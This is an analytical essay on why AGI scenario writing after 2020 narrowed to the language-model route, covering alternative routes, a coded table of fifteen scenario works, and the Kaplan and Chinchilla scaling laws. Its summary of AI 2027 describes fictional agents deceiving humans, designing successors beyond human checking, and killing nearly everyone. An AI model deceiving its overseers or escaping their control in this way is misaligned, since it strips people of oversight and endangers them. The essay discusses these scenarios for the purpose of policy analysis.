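# Why routes other than language models disappeared from AI scenarios after 2020

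## The routes to advanced AI and what scenarios are for

Governments, companies and researchers test their plans against scenarios, which describe how the future of artificial intelligence (AI) might unfold. Many scenarios focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Before 2020, writing about AGI often named several technical routes to it, such as copying a human brain in software, letting agents learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, and joining neural networks to symbolic logic. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, as did influential work on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's error and its size, data and computing power. Since about then, most scenarios have assumed a single route, in which developers train large language models with ever more computing power and build agents out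 of them.

Specialists once considered many routes to human-level AI. In 2009, thirteen of them met to draw a roadmap but could not agree on one, and each tended to favour the path that suited their own research. The organisers ended up comparing the task to climbing a mountain with many possible paths, the easiest of which is hard to pick out. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) retold the episode in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* to argue for a new map, drawn with methods that typically hold thirty to fifty linked scenarios, rather than the two to eight of traditional methods. By contrast, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote as a shared baseline for British policymakers, does not include the technical method developers use to build AI among its six uncertainties.

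Experts still disagree about whether enlarging existing systems will be enough to reach AGI or whether fundamentally new approaches are needed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction and checking, calls this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". It is puzzling, then, that the scenarios give the question so little room.

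Part of the difficulty is that AGI has no agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the main companies' definitions. OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as AI that matches humans at all tasks. The choice of definition can favour one route. Under a test of economic output, it doesn't matter how a machine acquired its skill. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and by that definition, good performance that depends on enormous amounts of training data is weak evidence of intelligence.

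### Scenarios, scenario sets and forecasts

The strategist Herman Kahn took the word "scenario" from the film trade while working at RAND, reportedly because he liked that it stressed storytelling over forecasting. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) collected more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than the field's complaints of confusion suggested. They concluded that a scenario is a possible and plausible narrative about the future and the outside forces at work in it. It also belongs to a set of scenarios, prepared systematically as meaningful alternatives to one another.

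That last property matters most for AI. A scenario set is a group of scenarios written together to cover the important uncertainties, which a single story cannot do, however detailed it is. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 text by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows one storyline of rapid progress that splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown. Both endings follow from the same account of how AI became so capable, and the text offers no alternative to that account.

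The scenarios in a set differ along uncertainty axes, which are open questions whose answers distinguish the scenarios. The standard way to choose axes, described in GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), starts with a list of the forces driving change in a policy area. Participants place each force on a grid by its importance and the certainty of its outcome. Important forces with certain outcomes need action now. Important forces with uncertain outcomes become "critical uncertainties", and participants turn each into an axis between two opposite outcomes, such as high and low productivity growth. Crossing two independent axes gives four scenarios.

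The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as axes are added. GO-Science built the first version of its AI scenarios in 2023 from five critical uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left thirteen, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

A question can drop out of a scenario set at the first stage, before the narratives are written, if participants think its answer is certain or unimportant for the policy at hand. The technical route to AGI could be dropped for either reason. A planner may believe it is settled that AGI will come from language models. Or she may think that a labour ministry needs to know what AI can do in 2030 but not how it works inside, in which case an axis for capability is enough. GO-Science's capability axis does include the question of whether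 algorithms will constrain progress. The second reason is reasonable where the subject is jobs, but weaker for a rule that takes effect at a given amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), because a different kind of system might need far more or far less of it.

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an outcome, whereas GO-Science deliberately left the likelihood of its AI scenarios out of scope. Most forecasting models also project past trends and assume that the system keeps operating in the same way. GO-Science warns that these models become unreliable over longer periods, as the world changes. A change in the basic method of building AI would be one such change.

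The two also treat unlikely cases differently. Someone who has to name the most likely path to AGI can ignore a route with a 5 per cent chance and will usually be right. A planner has to weigh the loss that preparation could avert against its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the route succeeds, *L* the loss that preparation would avert if it did, and *c* the cost of preparing. On average, preparation is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, so a 5 per cent route is worth preparing for if the avoidable loss is more than twenty times the cost. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a conflict over Taiwan and an attack on the scale of 9/11 both need comprehensive plans, even if planners consider them unlikely.

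This does not mean that planners must keep every proposed route. An exercise cannot include every possible scenario, and Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing those that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where preparation is lacking. Plausibility is the weakest of these criteria. In *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, Fildes (2022) complains that scenario writers neglect forecasting and that it remains unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories. He has a point, because the sum above needs a value for *p* and a good story does not provide one. If a route has become much less likely since 2020, the case for including it is weaker than it was, though there may still be some reason to include it.

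### How developers build a language model

In AI, a paradigm is the shared basic method developers use to build the leading systems of a period. The current one centres on the large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Nearly all these models use the transformer, a design that lets the network weigh every part of a passage against every other part.

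The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather and filter an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and divide it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. This quantity is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the correct token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but only as a by-product of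 predicting text.

Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. The reward can reflect human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and computer code, a program's check of the result. Developers also train models to work through a problem in explicit written steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Post-training used to take less compute than pretraining. Over the past year it has started to match and overtake pretraining in compute use, according to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

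To make an agent, developers connect a trained model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The model plans a step, carries it out with one of these tools, reads the result and plans again. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns during a task is stored only in its notes or in the text it is currently processing.

### The other routes

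Reinforcement learning can also be used to train a machine entirely from scratch. An agent that starts with no knowledge acts in a simulated world, collects rewards and gradually improves. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2016, in which a scripted teacher sets tasks for the learner. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe it as a kind of kindergarten, though it puts more weight on natural language than most work in the field. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) lists the known drawbacks of this approach, including the vast amount of experience such agents need and the danger that they learn the wrong thing from a badly specified reward.

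Whole brain emulation would not require a theory of intelligence. Engineers would scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. Sandberg notes in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013) that they would not need to understand what they had copied. The standard roadmap, *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), treated the goal as achievable by extending existing technologies, and contrasted it with AI in this respect. A group at Carboncopies is working on an update to the roadmap.

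Brain-like learning algorithms borrow the brain's principles without copying any individual brain. In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues proposed a list of ingredients that included an infant's grasp of how objects move and what other people intend, the ability to build new concepts out of old parts, causal models, and learning how to learn. Researchers hope these will let machines learn a lot from little data, as children do. Some proposals also change the hardware, using artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses.

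In hybrid systems, a neural network handles perception and pattern recognition, and a symbolic component manipulates explicit rules and statements, so that each step of a deduction can be inspected. Some researchers doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI and expect it to require other innovations. Sarma and colleagues list better integration of neural and symbolic components as one of them.

Another route is to build agents that learn a world model. These agents predict how their surroundings will change and what their own actions would do, and they can try out a plan in the model before acting. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model, sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns abstract representations from observation instead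 of predicting tokens. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) also presents world models as a promising foundation for AGI.

In the sixth route, which Eric Drexler proposed in 2019, many narrow services each perform a bounded task, and general ability belongs to the whole collection rather than to any single machine.

### Where one route ends and another begins

Today's leading systems take in images and audio, use tools and are trained at length with reinforcement learning, so they retain parts of several older routes. Whether those routes disappeared after 2020 or merged into the language-model route depends on what counts as a separate route.

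Genewein and colleagues separate "evolutions" of the current paradigm from "paradigm shifts". The evolutions include longer working memory, learning that continues after release, and training agents to make decisions in interactive environments. The possible shifts include pulse-based neurons on brain-like chips, pretraining by reinforcement learning, and explicit representations of world models. They report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are insufficient for human-level AGI and that some of these evolutions will be necessary. A scenario can therefore include much new research and still rest on one route.

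Their distinction has a flaw. They call a design an evolution partly because a large community already works on it with frontier-scale models, so a radically different design would become an evolution merely by becoming popular. A more stable test is whether a pretrained language model supplies most of the system's competence. If it does, the system is a development of the language-model route, but if engineers could remove that model and keep most of the competence, the system belongs to another route.

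By this test, a model that also handles images and audio is still a development of the language model, since developers train one network on text, images and audio together. A network that replaced the transformer would also count, as long as it still learned by predicting text. Robots are harder to classify. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which *Bounded Alignment* (2025) describes as joining a language model to a component that predicts actions. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) groups them with language models in one family of large pretrained systems. They also count as developments of the language model, but a robot that acquired most of its skill by moving about in the world would not.

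Reinforcement learning is the most debatable case. It counts here as a separate route only if a system learns by reward from the first step, however much of the compute reinforcement learning uses. The agent in Mikolov's kindergarten began with nothing, whereas today's models begin with what they learned from an enormous body of human writing. If reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining, anyone who prefers to classify by compute could conclude that the older route was absorbed into language models rather than abandoned.

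World models can be a development of language models or a separate route. A language model may form an internal picture of the world while learning to predict text, which is a development, but LeCun's design drops token prediction and is a separate route. Hybrids divide in a similar way. A language model that calls a code interpreter is still a language model, whereas a symbolic reasoner that uses a language model only to read questions and phrase answers is a separate route. Drexler's services would be a new way of organising language models if a thousand agents ran on copies of one model, but a separate route if they were a thousand separately trained specialists.

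Language models working as AI researchers might also invent their own successor. If that successor had no language model at its core, it would count as a different route, even though language models invented it. Sarma and colleagues describe a sceptical view that this cannot happen, because new architectures require conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. Genewein and colleagues list work from 2026 that makes this view harder to defend, including an AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though finding a proof is a different kind of work from inventing a learning method.

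## What scenario texts contained before and after 2020

The scenario texts are the best check on the claim that other routes disappeared. The fifteen works compared here were not chosen at random. Most are widely read or come from governments, and three are included because they looked likely to contradict the claim. The counts describe only these works and are not a reliable guide to AI writing in general.

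Each work is coded by the largest role it gives to any route whose core is not a pretrained language model. The code is "absent" if no such route appears, and "mentioned" if the text names one, or says a new method may be necessary, but builds no events on it. "Variant" means that a version or later stage of a scenario depends on another route. "Full" means that another route has its own scenario, or that the work is organised partly around the choice of route. General talk of machine learning doesn't count, because before 2020 the term could have meant almost any method.

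### Before 2020

The philosopher Nick Bostrom began *Superintelligence* (2014) with five paths to a mind far beyond the human level: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks linking people and machines. He thought having several paths made it more likely that one would succeed, though he expected little from brain–computer interfaces.

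The paths also matter later in the book. Bostrom modelled the speed of improvement as the effort and skill applied to a system divided by how hard the system is to improve, and he discussed that difficulty separately for different paths. Another chapter describes an economy full of copied minds, in which competition drives wages down towards the cost of running a copy. The book leaves the AI path vague. It could mean imitating evolution, educating a "child machine" of the kind Alan Turing imagined, or something nobody had thought of yet.

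Robin Hanson, an economist, wrote the most detailed scenario of the period. *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", arrive within about a century and before any other AI of human ability. Hanson uses ordinary economics to argue that employers who can copy a good worker cheaply will do so until wages fall to the cost of the hardware, and that the economy might then double every month or so. The book also covers the ems' cities, working lives and friendships. Like later authors who left out emulation, Hanson considered only one route, because he expected conventional AI research to need two to four centuries at its past pace.

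The physicist Max Tegmark described more futures but fewer ways of building superintelligence. *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a team that secretly builds Prometheus, a program that excels at designing better AI. A later chapter describes twelve long-run outcomes, from a libertarian utopia to self-destruction, which differ in who holds power and whether humans survive. Uploaded minds and cyborgs live in some of these worlds, but none of the twelve outcomes depends on how engineers built the first superintelligence.

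Eric Drexler's 2019 report on comprehensive AI services presents a full alternative model, though it has no dates or plot. Drexler argued that AI development would itself become a set of automated services. AI could then help improve AI without any single agent that rewrites its own code or pursues its own long-term goals. In the same year, Gruetzemacher and Paradice planned a map organised around the choice of route, but they only compared methods for drawing it.

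The early scenarios were less varied than they seem. Between them, the five works cover brain emulation and AI services at length, but they contain no scenarios for learning by reward from scratch, brain-like learning, hybrid systems or world models, although researchers were working on all four. Most of the variety came from Hanson and Drexler writing about different machines, and only Bostrom's work had much variety within it.

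Many early scenarios also didn't specify the method used to build the AI. Prometheus could be almost any kind of program, though a reader in 2026 will probably picture a language model. Some of the apparent loss of variety therefore comes from language models filling in a detail that earlier scenarios left open. A scenario that leaves the method open stays usable when the technology changes, but planners can't use it to work out what to measure or regulate.

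### After 2020

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, a year after GPT-3. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026, including larger models that handle images as well as text, chatbots with mass audiences, AI propaganda and the first clumsy agents. All the AI development in it builds on the language models of the time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued for the same assumption in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted tenfold increases in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, then added the gains from letting models use tools and reason for longer. From this he concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. If this growth did not produce AGI, he expected much slower progress afterwards, because spending could not keep multiplying at that rate. He did not describe another route that might succeed in the meantime.

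In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios for advanced AI. The scenarios, which include a take-off, an arms race and a plateau, differ mainly in how fast AI advances and who controls it. *AI 2027*, from the same year, has a single storyline with two endings.

Government texts are more cautious and acknowledge that the method could change. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials wrote quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, warns that the most advanced systems may not always share the architecture and training data of today's language models, but its five scenarios do not differ in this respect. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology firms deploy capable narrow systems across the economy. These somewhat resemble Drexler's services, but the scenario's defining features are corporate control and the effect on jobs.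 In "AI Disappoints", capabilities have improved more slowly than many expected, and investors are looking for the next big development, though the summary does not suggest what that might be.

For the June 2026 set, GO-Science reviewed its earlier uncertainties and kept them with small changes. The evidence annex divides capability into eight sub-questions, including continual learning, the physical world, compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. None is about what kind of system will lead. GO-Science still discusses new designs in the annex, noting that progress in neuroscience could advance neuromorphic, or brain-like, computing, and that the transformer might prove to have fundamental limitations.

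The narratives leave less room for other routes. In all three scenarios where AI reaches or passes average human ability, GO-Science attributes progress to scaling existing architectures, more efficient algorithms, and better scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act). In the most extreme, "Take-Off", progress also comes from AI systems that automate AI research.

In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, released the working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has two variations, with names such as "Forgetful AI", "Digital-Only AI" and "Simple Robots", which differ in what the systems can do on nine scales, from language to physical manipulation. A forgetful AI has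 weak memory, for instance, but no variation assumes a different kind of machine.

The pace of progress is a poor substitute for the route, because different routes can produce the same pace. Hobbs and colleagues say that rapid progress could continue through larger training runs or through new algorithmic innovations as important as those of the past decade. Both routes belong to the same scenario. The difference may not matter to a finance ministry, but it matters to an agency that watches large data centres, which can see larger training runs coming but perhaps not new algorithms.

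Hobbs and colleagues base the numbers in their four scenarios on the length of task that leading systems can finish successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In software engineering that length was 137 minutes and had been doubling about every seven months. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the *n*th takes *T* × *r*ⁿ⁻¹, where *r* is 1 if progress continues, 1.3 if it slows and 0.9 if it accelerates. If progress stalls, the length doubles once and then stops growing. By mid-2030 the length is about four hours if progress stalls, two days if it slows, 24 days if it continues, and more than a month if it accelerates.

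All four figures thus come from one curve, adjusted in different ways. A rival kind of system would probably start well below that curve, since new methods usually perform worse than mature ones. An extrapolation from the leading systems would miss it until it caught up. Hobbs and colleagues do say that the extrapolation was one input among many, that the exact projections are illustrative, and that their scenarios do not cover every plausible future.

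The nine specialists the team interviewed, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, said more about method than the scenarios show. Concerns recorded in the annex include the limits of learning from correlations and the need for hybrid, or neurosymbolic, methods. Some experts thought that true causal reasoning would require new architectures. The paper's chapter on uncertainties also calls world models a promising design for robots. But the eight interview questions covered capability levels, human involvement, evidence and timing, not how the systems of 2030 would work. This may be one reason the answers about architecture ended up in an annex.

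### Works that kept several routes

The clearest counterexample is Daniel Eth's *Paths to High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021), which describes part of a model for the MTAIR project, an attempt to map the arguments about risk from advanced AI. The model has separate branches for deep learning with ordinary improvements, evolutionary methods, hybrids of statistical and symbolic AI, approaches from cognitive science, brain emulation, and neuromorphic AI. Each branch has its own hardware and software requirements, and machine intelligence arrives when any one branch meets both.

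RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues against treating ever larger language models as the only route to AGI and surveys alternatives, including hybrids of neural and symbolic methods. It offers advice for policymakers but doesn't follow any of the alternatives through a series of events.

In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues describe paradigm shifts as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. They call predicting such shifts "near impossible" but say that this is no reason to dismiss them. Most of the section on paradigm shifts still covers developments of current methods, which they say give a more concrete picture of the research. To reduce the uncertainty, they recommend studying the general theory of superintelligence, which should hold for any machine.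 Because the pathways start after AGI, the report covers how a new paradigm might overtake AGI but not how one might reach it first.

The table codes all fifteen works. An end date is the year in which a text's main events or projections stop.

| Work | End date | Other routes | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | None fixed | Full | Five paths; an economy of emulations |
| Hanson, 2016 | Within about a century | Full | Whole book on emulation |
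| Tegmark, 2017 | None fixed; looks ahead 10,000 years | Mentioned | Uploads and cyborgs in some outcomes |
| Drexler, 2019 | None fixed | Full | General ability from many services |
| Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019 | None fixed | Full | Proposed map of routes, not drawn |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | 2026 | Absent | – |
| Eth (MTAIR), 2021 | None fixed | Full | A branch for each route |
| GO-Science, 2023 set | 2030 | Mentioned | Definition of frontier AI; investors' search |
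| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About 2030 | Absent | – |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | About 2030 | Mentioned | Designs by AI agents, late in the story |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | About 2030 | Mentioned at most | No scenario or axis |
| RAND, *Charting Multiple Courses*, 2025 | None fixed | Full | Survey of alternatives |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | 2030 | Mentioned | Robots; expert interviews |
| GO-Science, June 2026 set | 2030, outlook to 2040 | Variant | Outlook of one scenario |
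| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | None fixed | Full | One of four pathways |

Four of the five earlier works have the highest code, compared with three of the ten later ones. Most of the later texts still mention that something other than today's method might be necessary, so "disappearance" is too strong a word for the overall change. Scenarios in which another route arrives first did disappear, and none of the seven later works with an end date contains one.

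Some of these codes are debatable. The June 2026 set is coded "variant" because of a passage about new model architectures, but a new architecture could still be a language model, so a stricter reader would lower the code to "mentioned". The three later works coded "full" are inventories of routes. A reader who counts only narratives would find no full treatment after 2020, and before 2020 only Hanson's book and perhaps Bostrom's chapter on copied minds. That would be a fall from at most two to zero, which is too small to call a collapse.

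The type of text also changed. The earlier works are mostly books and long essays by academics, while many of the later ones are short-range exercises for governments or detailed forecasts by people close to AI companies. If officials had written five-year scenarios in 2015, those might not have included emulation either.

### New routes as delay

Recent texts that discuss another route usually give it a later date. Sarma and colleagues, who criticize current forecasting methods, divide expert opinion into three positions. The second position covers a wide range, so it takes up two rows here.

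| Position | What is still missing | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More scaling, with AI helping in research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, moderate | Targeted innovations, such as better links between neural networks and symbolic reasoning | AGI in the 2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical | More radical departures from current methods | AGI possibly in the 2050s or later |
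| Economic sceptics | Factories, robots, regulation and time for organisations to adjust | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Positions that depart further from scaling have later dates for AGI. The second position is narrower than its name suggests. According to Sarma and colleagues, its members agree that AGI will be reached through deep learning but will require much more than scale. The table therefore has no row for brain emulation or for systems built mainly on symbolic logic.

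The government texts also associate new methods with later AGI. GO-Science says that AGI may come significantly later than 2030 if it needs a major change of paradigm, and possibly earlier if developers can extend current techniques fast enough. In the OECD's stalled scenario, progress stalls because no breakthroughs comparable to the transformer appear.

This contains a mistake, or at least an unstated assumption. Suppose language models would reach AGI in one year and a second route would reach it in a different year. If researchers pursue both, AGI arrives in the earlier year, so adding the second route can bring the date forward or leave it unchanged, but cannot push it back. Eth's model and Bostrom's argument from the number of paths both work this way. With made-up figures, if language models have a 50 per cent chance of success by 2035 and an independent second route has 10 per cent,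 the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 55 per cent.

A new route means delay only if serious work on it starts after language models have failed. That assumption may be roughly right, because a rival method needs money, chips and talented people, and may not get them while the leading method is still improving. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come in response to the current approach reaching its limits, and think researchers may pursue them more intensely then. But they also expect progress on their four pathways to run in parallel, which fits the "whichever is earlier" model better.

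Someone can believe that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI without expecting it to arrive as late as the 2050s, which complicates the delay view. Sarma and colleagues use Yann LeCun as a leading example of someone who wants a new paradigm, but in October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, with a long tail of later possibilities. A decade from then is 2034, only a little after the early 2030s, when scaling maximalists expect it.

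The June 2026 British set has the fullest version of the delay story. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows after 2028 because of limits in compute, data and current architectures. In the outlook to 2040, fundamentally new architectures seem necessary, and developers may find some that rely less on scaling laws. GO-Science suggests that organisations may have more time to prepare, or that a sudden breakthrough may catch them off guard after years of disappointment. It spends a few sentences on the second possibility, which is a real planning problem.

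A new architecture can also disappear from a set of scenarios when other people adapt the set. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, and GO-Science presents the result as a case study. The department treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept three of the five scenarios: "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". In all three, progress comes partly from scaling existing architectures. The department dropped "Slow Burn", the only scenario in which a new architecture plays any part, because it paired that architecture with weak AI. This was a sensible choice for a department worried about the effects of powerful AI on hospitals, and probably nobody involved thought of it as a decision about technical routes.

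### New routes as something AI invents

In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of agents, each of which helps build the next. By early 2027 they have found ways to let a model reason and remember in streams of numbers instead of written words. This is a large technical change, but by the test set out earlier it is still a development of the language-model route.

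A greater change comes later, in the ending where the race continues, when Agent-4 has learned to understand its own inner workings in detail. It uses that knowledge to design Agent-5, whose thinking resembles an extremely complex computer program more than a mass of opaque numbers. One could call this a new paradigm, but it only widens a lead that language-model agents already had, and by then humans have largely lost the ability to check the work. This ending also includes brain scanning. After the AI has killed nearly everyone, robots scan the victims' brains and store copies.

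The other ending depends partly on a design choice. The company goes back to models that reason in readable English, which lets people catch the AI deceiving them. The scenario clearly assumes that the way a system works can decide how things turn out, but it explores that idea within one family of systems.

Other texts contain milder versions of the idea. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Hobbs and colleagues say AI systems could find algorithmic innovations by themselves, or help engineers test ideas faster. In the British "Take-Off" scenario, automated research leads to rapid rounds of improvement, but GO-Science doesn't say whether the improved systems still resemble the old ones.

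A new paradigm could plausibly come from language models that help with AI research, perhaps more plausibly than from a lone laboratory having a bright idea. AI already contributes to AI research, and Genewein and colleagues think that even a system producing training data for its successor can count as recursive improvement. But if every scenario requires language models to succeed before an alternative can appear, none can describe an alternative that succeeds because they fell short, or one that a smaller company or another country develops while the leaders are scaling. The first warning of such an alternative might not come from the large training runs that everyone is watching.

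### What a 2030 horizon leaves out

The narrowing is partly a result of the scenarios' end date. A scenario that ends in 2030 can include only what could plausibly matter by then. The OECD paper appeared less than five years before 2030, and the second British set, published in June 2026, appeared about four years before. The transformer, the most successful design of the period, took five years to go from a research result to a mass product. The timeline in the first British set, from GO-Science, dates its invention to 2017 and the release of ChatGPT to 2022. A similarly promising method discovered in June 2026 would miss the end date unless it developed faster.

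A shorter planning horizon can change priorities a lot. If a route has a 20 per cent chance of success by 2045 but only a 1 per cent chance by 2030, the earlier rule for weighing preparation against its cost gives different answers for the two dates. A planner looking to 2045 should prepare if the avoidable loss is more than five times the cost, while one looking to 2030 should prepare only if it is more than a hundred times the cost. Yet some preparations, such as passing new laws or training inspectors, take so many years that work on a danger expected in the late 2030s would have to start before 2030.

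Among the later works in the table, all three with no fixed end date give other routes full treatment, and none of the seven with an end date does. This doesn't prove that the horizon is the cause, because the ten works were hand-picked and the three undated ones are also the inventories. The June 2026 set allows a rough check within a single document, since each of its five scenarios has both a 2030 narrative and an outlook to 2040. If a short horizon were the whole explanation, new architectures should appear across the longer outlooks, but they appear in only one. In the other four, GO-Science writes about growth, jobs, security and geopolitics through the 2030s without saying that the underlying method might change.

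The 2030 horizon explains the absence of brain emulation well, since hardly anyone expects it by then. It works less well for world models and hybrid systems, which already exist in early forms and have well-known advocates, including LeCun. Someone could write a 2030 scenario in which one of these overtakes language models without assuming a new discovery. Such a scenario might be unlikely, but neither Hobbs and colleagues nor GO-Science assign likelihoods, so low probability alone can't explain its absence.

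The choice of horizon depends partly on which route to AGI a writer expects to succeed. Some reasons for a near date are practical, since officials plan on short cycles and a date only a few years off keeps a scenario concrete. But 2030 also became a natural stopping point because AGI forecasts had moved so close. Many of those forecasts rest on the growth of training compute, including the biological-anchors model, which compares computing power with the brain's. Writers who expect language models to reach AGI soon will choose a near date, which leaves little time for other routes.

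## What the scaling experiments justified

Writers who set scenarios in the next few years generally assume that language models will keep improving at a roughly predictable rate. That assumption goes back to experiments OpenAI published in 2020, which measured how much language models improve as they get larger. The experiments did not compare language models with any other route to AI.

### The scaling laws and their correction

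In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and the training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The researchers also varied the number and width of the layers, the length of the passages and how many passages the network processed at each step. They measured each model's loss, the average of −log *q* introduced earlier, on text it had not seen.

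Loss depended mainly on scale and hardly at all on the shape of the network. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a similarly large model with 48 narrower ones. As scale increased, the loss fell along power laws, in which multiplying an input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. The loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, the amount of data raised to −0.095, and compute raised to −0.050. Each law holds only while nothing else is in short supply, and the compute law assumes that developers choose the best model size for their compute budget.

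With an exponent of 0.050, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. If the loss starts at 2 (in natural logarithms), the probability a model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 13.5 to 16.8 per cent. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute (2²⁰).

The scaling trends were appealing because they were regular. Some held across more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could train small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. It was harder to ask funders to support a new idea that had no such trend behind it.

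Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves had to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Two of their laws contradicted each other at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), though they thought this figure could be ten times too high or too low. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. They trained older recurrent networks for comparison, but these also learned by predicting text.

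Part of the practical advice drawn from the scaling experiments was wrong. The advice was to spend most extra compute on bigger models, so that with ten times the compute, a model would be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. It led to very large models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). After training over 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

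"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) attributes much of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the training schedule. During training, developers gradually shrink the adjustments they make to the model's parameters, and the best schedule for this depends on how long training will last. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run. Losses measured partway through a long run were therefore higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached, which distorted the apparent value of more data. Many of the team's models were also much smaller than those in the 2022 paper.

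Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, more than seven points above Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on partly reconstructed data, disputes some of the original fitted estimates and their confidence intervals.

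Several leading developers followed a mistaken scaling rule for about two years, which shows that smooth curves can mislead. But correcting the rule made the language-model route look better, because developers could get more from the same compute. It also made good text scarcer.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

In May 2020, OpenAI extended the trend by training eight models on 300 billion tokens each (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10²³, operations. That is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of the amount at which Kaplan's laws give conflicting predictions. The loss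 still departed only slightly from the predicted line.

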